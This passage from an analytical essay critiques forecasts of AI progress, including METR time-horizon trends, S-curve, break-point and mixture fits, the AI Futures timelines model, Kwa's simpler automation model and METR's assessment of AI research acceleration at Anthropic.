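METR's doubling times give a rough idea of how uncertain *k* could be, although Ho and colleagues used a different conversion. If capability grows by 0.55 units a year, one unit corresponds to 3.1 doublings of the horizon when horizons double every seven months, and to 5.1 when they double every 131 days. Three years of that growth would multiply the horizon by 35 at the lower conversion rate and by 330 at the higher one, a more than ninefold difference. Even at the higher rate, the ends of the capability interval change the projected horizon by factors of only about 3 and 3.5.

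The conversion also extends well beyond anything METR had measured. The longest horizons were a few hours when Ho and colleagues published in late 2025, while seventeen 40-hour weeks is 680 hours. A straight conversion over that range assumes that the relation between human time and AI difficulty stays the same, but Nguyen and Fithian found that it already bends between 2 and 30 minutes.

The range of 2.6 to 30 weeks may be too narrow, because it leaves out two ordinary exponential fits to METR's data. The 207-day trend, continued from o1, gives a horizon of just under two 40-hour weeks in October 2028, and the 131-day trend, continued from Opus 4.5, gives about 36 weeks.

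## Fitting different curves to the same data

Most projections from METR's trend assume that time horizons grow exponentially, whichever tasks or years the analyst uses. Allowing the growth rate to change hardly affects a forecast for next year, but it can shift the predicted date of a milestone in the 2030s by years. In one reanalysis, three curves that fit METR's data about equally well reach a horizon of 125 years at dates from December 2029 to July 2032, while a fourth almost never reaches it.

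### Why early data can't locate a ceiling

An S-curve for the time horizon has the formula

$$h(t) = \frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

where *L* is the ceiling, *k* is the early growth rate and *t*₀ is the inflection date, when the horizon is half of *L*. Long before the inflection, the exponential in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters, which leaves

$$h(t) \approx L\,e^{k(t-t_0)} = \left(L\,e^{-kt_0}\right)e^{kt}$$

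Well before its inflection, a logistic curve is approximately exponential. The ceiling *L* and the inflection date *t*₀ affect this early growth only through the combination *Le*^(−*kt*₀), where *k* is the growth rate, so early data can determine that combination but not *L* or *t*₀ separately. If we double the ceiling and move the inflection one doubling time later, the early curve stays the same. With a seven-month doubling time, ceilings of 40 hours and 2,560 hours fit early data equally well if the higher one has its inflection 42 months later.

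Only the bend can tell them apart, and it starts out very small. Dividing the S-curve by the exponential that it grew out of gives exactly

$$\frac{h(t)}{L\,e^{k(t-t_0)}} = 1-\frac{h(t)}{L}$$

At a tenth of the ceiling, the S-curve is 10% below the exponential. At the inflection it is 50% below, or one doubling behind. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon, listed in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, runs from 75 to 348 minutes, which is more than a factor of two on either side of the estimate. A single model's result at the inflection could therefore still be consistent with exponential growth.

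Several models in a row would show the bend more clearly. On a log axis, a logistic curve's growth rate is *k*(1 − *h*/*L*), so the doubling time at the inflection point is twice what it was at the start. Doubling times that keep getting longer would therefore be a sign of a ceiling.

### The Wharton S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) concluded in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the inflection point had already passed. They fitted an S-curve to 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and it placed the inflection at June 6, 2025. METR had reported that its own S-curve fit placed the inflection far in the future. The mean squared error was 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential.

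That comparison is much weaker than it looks, because the errors are measured in minutes and the latest models therefore determine the result. A 20% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162-minute horizon adds about 70 to the mean squared error, while a tenfold error on GPT-2's two-second horizon adds less than 0.01. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, where the tenfold error counts about 160 times as much as the 20% one.

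The curves were also fitted to different targets. Ge and colleagues chose the S-curve's parameters to minimise squared error in minutes, then scored both curves on the same measure. Refitting the exponential to that target, using the horizons in Epoch AI's table, lowers its error from 340 to about 85. Roughly four-fifths of the gap therefore came from the fitting target rather than the shape of the curve.

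The S-curve still scores better than the exponential (27 versus 85, where lower is better), but it has three parameters instead of two, and both scores come from the data the analysts used to fit the curves. It also fits the older models very poorly. An S-curve with that inflection date that is steep enough to pass through the recent models gives GPT-2 a horizon of less than a thousandth of a second. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the differing targets and the in-sample scores make the comparison unfair.

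### Multiplying S-curves together

Their other model tries to explain why growth has looked exponential. It treats a model's horizon as the product of its base ability and a boost from reasoning:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1+\gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

Here *d* is the release date, *b* and *r* are both S-curves, and the boost applies only to models that reason. The fit puts the inflection point in November 2024 for base ability and in June 2026 for reasoning. The second date falls after the data ends, so it depends heavily on assuming that reasoning follows an S-curve.

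Ge and colleagues also tried exponentials and flexible splines in place of the two S-curves. The S-curves had an error of 204, the splines 512 and the exponentials 2,875. This ranking is weak evidence about growth, because the exponentials' large error comes from how the models were fitted and scored. Ge and colleagues fitted them to the successes and failures on individual tasks, then measured their error in minutes. The exponential version becomes a plain exponential when *γ*₂ is close to zero, so it could hardly have eight times the error of METR's line if both had been fitted to the same target.

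A theorem in the paper describes a simplified version, the product of *n* evenly spaced S-curves:

$$f(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(x-i\alpha), \qquad \alpha\ge 2$$

Ge and colleagues prove that *f* grows roughly like *e*^(*nx*) before the first inflection, continues to grow at a declining rate until the last, and then stays between 1/4 and 1. The reason is easy to see on a log axis, where the product becomes a sum and the growth rate is

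$$\frac{d\log f}{dx}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-\sigma(x-i\alpha)\big)$$

Each component adds about 1 to the growth rate until its inflection approaches, and almost nothing afterwards. With three components, the rate falls from about 3 to 2, then 1, then 0. Progress continues long after the first component levels off, but it stops once all three have levelled off unless somebody invents a new one.

In the theorem's version, though, growth on a log axis can only slow down, but METR's horizons sped up around 2024. The fitted model can reproduce a speed-up because it includes the factor 1 + *γ*₂*r*, which stays near 1 until reasoning begins to matter and then climbs. The theorem leaves that factor out, so it is a poor guide to the period the paper is meant to explain.

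Ge and colleagues say they aim to "highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. They are right that a good fit to past data doesn't rule out a plateau. But their estimated inflection dates are just as fragile, as results from the next few AI models showed.

### Later models and the fitted ceiling

An S-curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The Wharton curve's inflection point was June 6, 2025, when METR's record time horizon was between o3's 91 minutes and Grok 4's 110, so the curve's ceiling was about 200 minutes.

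Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the Wharton data and had an estimated horizon of 289 minutes. The lower end of its interval was 109 minutes, so this estimate alone didn't refute the ceiling. Opus 4.6 refuted it in the same month as the paper, because the lower end of its interval was 5.3 hours (about 320 minutes), well above 200 minutes.

This rules out a ceiling near 200 minutes but not a much higher one. The product of two S-curves is harder to test with METR's data because its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026.

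### Four curves that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes a more careful comparison by changing only the curve and keeping the data and fitting method the same. It uses a Bayesian model in which each task has its own difficulty and each AI model has an ability. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task, so linear growth in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

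The reanalysis tries a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a saturating S-curve for ability. It scores each on how well it predicts results that the fit leaves out. The scores differ by at most about 6 points, which is too little to choose between them. These are the dates at which each curve reaches two horizons at 50% success, with 95% intervals:

| Curve for ability | One month | 125 years |
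|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The reanalysis estimates horizons differently from METR, so its dates are best compared with one another. The dates from the straight line and the quadratic are 10 months apart for a one-month horizon and 31 months apart for a 125-year horizon. The reanalysis uses the 125-year horizon because the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has treated a horizon of about that length as the threshold for fully automated coding.

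The analyst also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The estimated date barely moved from the one assumed at the start, so the data contained almost no information about it. Like a ceiling, such a date is hard to estimate because it is defined by behaviour far outside the observed range. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) raises a similar concern about the AI Futures Project's model, whose forecasts are very sensitive to how fast growth accelerates. METR says there is little data on that rate.

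Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original paper, replied that the reanalysis had left out data going back to GPT-2 in 2019. Kwa expected most of the curves to fit those early years badly, and a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law to fit best. The objection is reasonable because a longer record usually makes a bend much easier to detect.

The analyst then refitted all four curves to the full record, and their scores were even closer, within about 3 points of each other. The early models add a visible kink that no single smooth curve follows well, so the older data does little to distinguish the four.

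### Comparing AI with people instead of a fixed success rate

The case for faster growth looks stronger under a different measure. METR uses a fixed success rate of 50%, but the people in its tests also failed more often on longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a human-relative horizon, the task length up to which a model is more reliable than those people.

Both success rates follow logistic curves in the logarithm of task length *t*. If each curve has the form *σ*(*a* + *b* log *t*), with *b* negative, the curves cross where

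$$\log t^{*}=\frac{a_{\text{AI}}-a_{\text{human}}}{b_{\text{human}}-b_{\text{AI}}}$$

GPT-5's horizon at 50% success is 137 minutes, while the human testers' is 98 minutes. But human success falls more slowly as tasks get longer, so the two success curves cross at a task length of about four and a half hours. Horizons measured by this crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period.

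The proposal then compares exponential growth with a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters:

$$\text{AIC}=2p-2\log\hat{\mathcal L}, \qquad w_i=\frac{e^{-\Delta_i/2}}{\sum_j e^{-\Delta_j/2}}$$

Here *p* is the number of parameters, *L̂* is the likelihood of the data under the fitted curve, and Δ is a curve's AIC minus the lowest AIC. The weights *w* add up to one. With a correction for small samples, the hyperbola got 99% of the weight for the human-relative horizon and 45% for METR's. Both figures leave out GPT-2 and GPT-3 and, according to the proposal, are sensitive to which models are included.

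Much of the faster growth comes from how the measure is defined. The denominator approaches zero as the AI's slope approaches the human slope, so *t*\* can grow without limit even if the underlying improvement is steady. Opus 4.5 had a slope of −0.40, close to the human −0.38, and its human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. If the gap between the slopes were 0.03 instead of 0.02, the horizon would be about a century.

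The human data are also weak. METR thinks its testers had too little incentive to finish long tasks, and their fitted success rate at 16 hours is only 22%. If better-motivated people managed 50%, Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon would be 36 minutes. The projected date for AI to overtake people at every task length changes much less, from September 2026 with the measured human results to April 2027 if people would succeed 80% of the time. The hyperbola is so steep near its end that large changes in the horizon hardly move the date.

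Comparing AI with people is still sensible, since people aren't expected to succeed at half of all year-long projects either. But we can't trust the shape of the resulting trend without much better human data.

### Hilton's objection to superexponential fits

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, thinks forecasters should give less than about 5% weight to a superexponential curve fitted to METR's measurements. Hilton expects growth to accelerate eventually, as AI speeds up AI research, but objects to treating the faster growth since 2024 as the start of that acceleration and extrapolating the rate at which growth is speeding up.

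Hilton attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning for reasoning models, which began with little computing power that developers could increase very quickly. Suppose it used 1% as much computing power as older training methods, and its yearly growth factor was ten times theirs. It would catch up within two years, and after that it could grow only as fast as the total budget. A forecaster who fits an accelerating curve to those two years would mistake a temporary boost for a permanent change in the growth rate.

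There is also a theoretical reason to expect a straight line on a log axis. Training a model on tasks twice as long should take roughly twice as much computing power, because the model gets feedback half as often. If computing power grows exponentially, so should horizons. This assumes that a task's length for AI is proportional to its length for people, which Hilton later called speculative.

One of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, mostly agreed that past data don't distinguish exponential from superexponential growth. Their original forecast had still given the two equal weight, for conceptual reasons about what long tasks require.

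Hilton's alternative is to forecast one year ahead by fitting an exponential to the last year of data, and five years ahead by fitting one to the last five. This has held up reasonably well over a short period. METR's doubling time for models since 2024 was 89 days on its January tasks and about 110 days on the different set of tasks in its November update, so there is no sign yet of a return to a seven-month doubling time or of runaway acceleration.

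Mathematics might be an exception. In 2026 Hilton quoted Noam Brown, an AI researcher who had noticed that each year AI could solve problems that took people about ten times longer, from five seconds for school arithmetic to about 100 minutes for International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Brown guessed from this trend that AI might solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2028, but it solved one much sooner. Hilton says a confirmed break in the trend would be substantial evidence against the theoretical argument.

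It isn't confirmed yet. Developers announce the problems AI solves but rarely the ones it fails, and nobody knows how long people would have needed to solve a problem that is still unsolved. One reader also pointed out that scores on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability have not clearly accelerated. Hilton replied that the index may track how hard tasks are for AI, which doesn't necessarily rise at the same rate as the time people need to do them.

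### Testing for a trend break

Instead of bending smoothly, a trend can change slope at a particular date. The usual model adds one term to a straight line:

$$y=a+bt+c\,\max(0,\,t-\tau)$$

Before the break date *τ* the slope is *b*, and afterwards it is *b* + *c*. Epoch AI fitted this to the 17 models that set a record on the ECI between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 possible break dates and kept the one with the smallest squared error, April 8, 2024. The slope rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. (These points are much smaller than the units in the original paper by Ho and colleagues.)

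Epoch AI fitted the trend with and without a break, meaning a date when progress sped up. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), for which lower is better, was 43.6 with the break and 48.8 without it, which gives the model with the break about 93% of the Akaike weight. When Epoch AI resampled the data and repeated the fit, the model with the break had the better AIC 90% of the time. The 90% interval for the speed-up was wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the one for the date of the break ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

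The 93% is probably too high. The AIC penalty counts the break date as one ordinary parameter, but a search over thousands of dates has many chances to find an accidental bend. If there were five independent places to find a break, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one false alarm would be 23%. Resampling doesn't fix this, because most of the resampled records contain the same accidental bend.

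A better check is to simulate many records with no break, run the same search on each, and count how often it finds an improvement this large. The simulations should include permanent shocks, as in a random walk, because these produce long stretches of fast and slow growth that are easy to mistake for breaks.

Other analyses also find a break in METR's data but disagree on its date. Epoch AI dates it to October 2024, with a 40% speed-up. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates it to February or March 2024, several months before the release of o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and notes that several non-reasoning models are on the faster trend. *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations* finds that two line segments have a better AIC than a straight line or a quadratic.

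The data-science student Tomas Korenblit added a curve with a break to the Bayesian reanalysis, and the fit placed the break in early 2024. Korenblit used a method called stacking, which weights the curves with and without a break so that their mixture best predicts held-out results. The curve with the break got 64% of the weight, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win".

Some of the early dates may come from forcing the two segments to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump in September 2024, a continuous line has to start climbing earlier to reach the higher level. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allows for a jump by fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models. It compares eight curves on four measures, repeatedly fitting each to the data up to some date and checking its predictions for the next six months.

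Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best on the ECI, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the report doesn't give a precise growth rate. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. This may be because models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It may also be because there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

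This is better evidence than an in-sample fit, because each curve has to predict results that weren't used to fit it. But the researchers chose the eight curves after seeing most of the record, and they got the idea of separating out reasoning models from the speed-up they wanted to explain. The three measures that accelerated also mostly cover programming and mathematics, so they aren't three independent confirmations of a general speed-up.

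### The danger of choosing the window afterwards

An analyst who finds a break and then fits a line only to the later data uses the same points to choose the break and to estimate the new slope. The search favours dates with a large change in slope, so the estimate will tend to be too steep, even if the break is real. Starting a chart in 2024 because growth looks faster from there has the same effect. A rule fixed in advance, like Hilton's, avoids this, and so does testing the new slope on models released after those used to fit it.

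The ECI now has a year of such models. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. At 15.5 points a year, the frontier would have reached about 169 by early November 2026, and at the earlier pace of 8.3, about 160. According to Globaia, a science-communication group that charts Epoch AI's data, the frontier was at 174. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the top two scores.

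The new data therefore fit the faster slope, and a return to the earlier pace looks very unlikely for this period. They also count against the Wharton team's product model, which predicted that progress would level off from the middle of 2026.

The extra 5 points are weaker evidence that growth has sped up again. They equal less than four months of progress, and individual scores are often uncertain by 3 points or more. Epoch AI also re-estimates the index as it adds benchmarks, and GPT-4's score has changed from 126 to 122. Ho and colleagues warn that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single break, in which case a two-segment line would keep slightly underestimating new scores.

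### Combining the curves

A forecaster who can't choose between curves can give each a weight and mix their forecasts. In Bayesian terms, each curve's weight is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it assigned to the observed data. If all the curves predict the data equally well, the weights equal the priors.

The weight a forecaster gives each curve matters a great deal for distant dates. If the only candidates are the straight line and the quadratic from the four-curve reanalysis, a forecaster who gives the quadratic a 5% weight expects a 125-year horizon around the end of May 2032. One who gives it 50%, as *AI 2027* did for superexponential growth in general, expects it in spring 2031, 14 months earlier, from the same data.

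The spread of the mixture has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(y)=\sum_i w_i\,s_i^2+\sum_i w_i\,(m_i-\bar m)^2$$

Here *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of each curve's forecast, and *m̄* is the weighted average of the means. The first sum is the uncertainty within each curve's forecast, and the second is the disagreement between the curves, which no single curve's band includes. If the forecasts had the same mean, the mixture would be no wider than the widest of them, but when they give very different dates, the mixture is usually wider than any of them.

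If each interval is treated as roughly normal, the predicted dates for a 125-year horizon have standard deviations of about 7 months for the straight line, 12 for the power law and 11 for the quadratic. Mixing the three curves with equal weights gives a standard deviation of 17 months and a 95% range from about the end of 2028 to the middle of 2033. Disagreement between the curves accounts for about three-fifths of the mixture's variance. For a one-month horizon, it accounts for less than half, because the curves have had less time to diverge.

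Averaging the curves' forecasts can also mislead. Suppose two equally likely curves give horizons of one month and 100 years on the same date. Their ordinary average is about 50 years, which comes almost entirely from the faster curve, and their geometric mean is about three years. Neither number matches either curve's prediction, so it is better to report several percentiles, or the two scenarios with their weights.

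The saturating curve almost never reaches the longer horizons. If it gets even 10% of the weight, the mixture of curves has no finite mean date, and the upper end of a 95% interval is "never". A forecaster can still give a 90% chance that the horizon is reached eventually and a range of dates for that case. Leaving the curve out to get a finite mean would amount to giving it a prior of zero, which METR's data do not justify.

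## Replacing the line with a model of causes

METR's data aren't enough to determine which curve is right, so a forecaster who combines several has to weight them mostly by judgment. A causal model turns that judgment into explicit assumptions about what drives AI progress. It projects computing power, research labour and the automation of research, and calculates capability from them. The first serious test of the most detailed one, the AI Futures Model, came in November 2026, when METR estimated how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic. Fewer than 4% of the model's simulations had shown a speed-up that large, even with its most aggressive settings.

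### From a fitted slope to a calculated one

A forecaster who fits a line measures its slope once and assumes it stays the same. In a causal model, the slope is calculated from the causes of the trend, so it changes whenever those causes grow faster or slower.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models METR's time horizon as the product of computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows more slowly, the model projects that AI will reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than the trend line suggests. This assumes that AI doesn't improve its own software fast enough to make up for the slowdown.

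A model that allows for such self-improvement can instead give earlier dates than the line. Which causes a model includes can therefore determine whether its dates are earlier or later than the line's, before anyone has estimated any numbers.

### The loop in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 and replaced the forecasting model behind it that December. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) describes the new model, which follows a leading AI company through a repeating cycle.

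The inputs are forecasts of the company's computing power and its human workforce. AI agents add to the work of the human coders, on some tasks at first and eventually on all of them. Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments the company can run. How much it learns from each one depends on *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Together these make up research effort, *R*, which raises software efficiency, *S*: how much capability the company gets from a given amount of computing power. A standard equation for this step is

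$$\frac{S'}{S} = R\,S^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of software efficiency, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Multiplying *S* by the computing power used for training gives *effective compute*. Increasing effective compute makes AI more capable, so it can do more of the coding and has better research taste. That raises *R*, and the cycle starts again.

The equation shows why AI assistance has to keep improving to sustain faster progress. Suppose AI doubles research effort and then stops getting more useful. The growth rate of *S* doubles at first, but each further gain is harder than the last, so growth falls back to its old rate. Software efficiency settles at 2^(1/*β*) times what it would have been without the doubling, which is four times if *β* is 0.5.

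The model's first milestone is the *automated coder*, an AI so good that the company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The next is the *superhuman AI researcher*, which makes the company's human researchers obsolete too. The last is *superintelligence*, which far exceeds the best people at nearly all mental work.

Once AI does all the research, better coding helps less and less because experiments still need computing power. Progress then depends on research taste. If computing power is fixed and every doubling of effective compute brings *m* doublings of taste, the growth rate of *S* is proportional to *S*^(*m*−*β*). Progress accelerates if *m* is larger than *β* and slows if it is smaller. It accelerates in 38% of simulations that use the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the model's makers. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion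 be* models a similar loop with fixed computing power and estimates about a 60% chance that progress keeps accelerating, at least initially.

The December version still extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs, and it assumes that some horizon is long enough. The forecasters also have to guess many of the model's 33 parameters. They run the model many times with different values to get a range of dates, but the range reflects their guesses as much as any data.

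### How much harder each doubling gets

One parameter matters more than the rest before coding is automated. It says how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before, and its symbol is *d*. If the next doubling takes one unit of progress, the one after takes *d* units, then *d*², and so on. The total for *n* doublings is

$$1 + d + d^2 + \dots + d^{\,n-1} = \frac{1-d^{\,n}}{1-d}$$

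When *d* is 1, every doubling takes the same effort and growth is exponential. When *d* is below 1, the total effort for any number of doublings never exceeds 1/(1 − *d*), so the horizon reaches infinity after a finite amount of progress.

Small differences in *d* add up quickly. Take an AI with a one-hour horizon whose next doubling will take four months, and suppose effective compute grows steadily. With 2,000 working hours to a year, these are the waits:

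| *d* | Three work-years | 125 work-years | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 years | 6.0 years | Never |
| 0.99 | 4.0 years | 5.5 years | 33 years |
| 0.92 | 2.7 years | 3.2 years | 4.2 years |
| 0.85 | 1.9 years | 2.1 years | 2.2 years |

The full model widens these gaps because it includes an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power. A milestone delayed by two years falls in a period of slower progress and is delayed further. With the default settings, raising *d* from 0.92 to 1 moves superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With parameters chosen to give fast progress, raising *d* from 0.85 to 1 moves the date from December 2027 to November 2034.

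Thomas Kwa reports in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing *d* alone could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate *d* precisely. The accelerating curves that analysts have fitted to METR's data don't establish its value either.

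Other assumptions can offset much of the effect. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, got a date of 2029 for an automated coder with accelerating growth and 2034 with exponential growth. But exponential growth with the recent doubling time of about four months gave 2030. With Kokotajlo's other settings, the choice of which years to fit mattered nearly as much as the choice between accelerating and exponential growth.

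### Does the horizon have to become infinite?

The modellers set *d* below 1 mainly because an exponential curve never reaches infinity. If AI one day outperforms people on tasks of every length, there will be no length at which it starts to fail, so its time horizon will be infinite. For that to happen, growth must become faster than exponential at some point.

The argument has a gap under METR's definition of the horizon. People also fall below 50% success on long tasks, so an AI could outperform them at every length and still have a finite horizon. The argument works better for the human-relative horizon, which becomes infinite when AI is more reliable than people at all lengths.

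It also matters *why* AI fails at long tasks. If they are too difficult, a clever enough system might manage all of them. But a long task also has more steps, and a system that can do each one may still slip somewhere. If every step carries a small independent chance *ε* of a mistake that the system can't undo, its chance of finishing *n* steps is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

which falls to one half at about 0.69/*ε* steps. The horizon is then finite unless the error rate is exactly zero. Halving the error rate at regular intervals doubles the horizon each time, which is ordinary exponential growth, and it could go on indefinitely. An AI that checks its own work can undo many mistakes, but it would have to catch every serious one to make the horizon infinite. METR's eight-hour tasks are both longer and harder than its three-second ones, so its trend can't tell us which limit AI is running into.

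Even if the argument is correct, it provides very little information about dates. A *d* of 0.99 satisfies it, but the resulting curve is hard to distinguish from an exponential up to a horizon of 125 years. Growth could also stay exponential for another decade before it bends.

Kokotajlo preferred an accelerating curve on theoretical grounds, but in December 2025 doubted that the faster growth since 2024 was the start of the curve's rise toward infinity. Progress on other benchmarks had also sped up, and the theory gives no reason to expect those to go to infinity. Like Hilton, Kokotajlo thought a temporary boost from reinforcement learning was a more likely explanation.

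### titotal's critique and the rebuilt model

In June 2025, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2025) criticized the forecast behind *AI 2027*, which used an earlier form of the accelerating curve, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic response, describes the curve as the critique's main target. The response's author had also found the curve suspicious and had set its probability to roughly zero when experimenting with the code.

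The formula for *d* implies that a forecast from a curve like this can appear to rest on a measured horizon but hardly depend on it. Suppose *d* is 0.9, the next doubling takes four months and the target is 15 doublings away. If today's horizon turns out to be a hundredth of what we thought, the target is 6.6 doublings further off. Exponential growth would need more than two extra years to get there, but the accelerating curve needs only about four extra months, because each of those final doublings takes less than a month.

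In titotal's view, nobody should base decisions on a model that lacks both a strong conceptual justification and a record of fitting existing data. Lifland checked the critique for errors before titotal published it, agreed with parts of it and promised changes to the write-up, but still considered the model the least bad one available. Lifland argued that publishing the model let people see where the *AI 2027* dates came from and find mistakes. An update in early June had already dealt with some of the objections, though titotal thought most of them still applied. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the substance of the critique but argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

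Lifland was right that openness would expose mistakes. But being the least bad model is a weak recommendation, since every available model might be too poor to date anything. The group's own rebuild, six months later, suggests that titotal's distrust was justified. With Lifland's median parameters, the old model predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger version of the automated coder, in January 2027. The new one predicted it in December 2031. The modellers attributed the five-year difference to four changes:

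| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speed-up from AI before it automates all coding | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for horizon growth | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments added as an input | 1 year |

The two-year item includes a bug that had exaggerated how much AI would help in the near future. It also includes the old model's mistaken assumption that if AI permanently doubled research effort, software would permanently improve twice as fast, as though ideas never got harder to find. Overall, fixing the model changed the group's forecasts more than new evidence about AI did.

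By April 2026, new evidence had moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder back from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that they shortened their estimates of the current doubling time after METR revised its tasks and several strong models were released. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon that an automated coder would need at 80% success from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, which is a reasonable judgment but not based on a measurement. That change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

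### Eight parameters instead of 33

Kwa's alternative leaves out the time horizon altogether. The METR note, written in about 15 hours in February 2026, starts from the share *f* of AI research tasks that AI can do. AI does those tasks so quickly that they never hold anything up, and people concentrate on the rest. Research effort is

$$R = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\,\zeta}$$

Here *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is computing power, and the exponents *α* and *ζ* say how much each contributes. Software efficiency then grows by the same equation as before, and the automated share rises with effective compute along an S-curve:

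$$f = \sigma\big(v\,(\log(CS) - \log E)\big)$$

The constant *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* sets how fast automation spreads from there.

Kwa guessed that AI could do between a quarter and a half of the tasks in January 2026, which makes human tasks go 1.33 to 2 times as fast. At 99% automation, they go 100 times as fast. Research effort rises much less, because the labour exponent is only about 0.2 in the middle of Kwa's range. A hundredfold gain in labour therefore multiplies research effort by about 2.6, with experiments as the main constraint.

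The median simulation passes 99% automation in 2032, even though Kwa chose assumptions that mostly favour later dates, including no accelerating horizon and no point at which AI does everything. The result is most sensitive to *β* and *v*. If going from 50% to 73% automation takes a 37-fold gain in effective compute, the 99% date moves to about 2036.

Kwa concludes that the larger model's results hold up fairly well in the simpler model. That is somewhat reassuring, because the simpler model leaves out one of the larger model's most doubtful parts. But Kwa's parameter values are educated guesses, based partly on other timelines models, so some of the agreement comes from the choice of inputs.

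Neither model had a proper track record. Kwa wanted to backtest the simple one but judged that this probably couldn't be done, because the model describes what happens when AI automates research, and AI had automated very little research before 2025.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

METR sent staff into Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, which made it possible to compare prediction with measurement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

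METR estimates that recent progress on well-specified tasks has been twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. The most visible evidence for this is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its yearly rise went from about 15 points to about 29, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. The new rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

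The interval again leaves out uncertainty from the choice of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave speed-ups of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that adding models from all developers gave 1.4 times. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

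Outsiders can't reproduce the main result from public models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public releases are compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in the rate of progress. Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading.

The cause of the speed-up is even harder to check. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably helped to start it in late 2025. It also judged that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but Anthropic removed the supporting evidence from the public version. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, so readers have to take the 80% partly on trust. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers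 at both organisations were unsure how to combine them.

A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows how much can depend on such estimates. In it, METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

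### How badly did the model miss?

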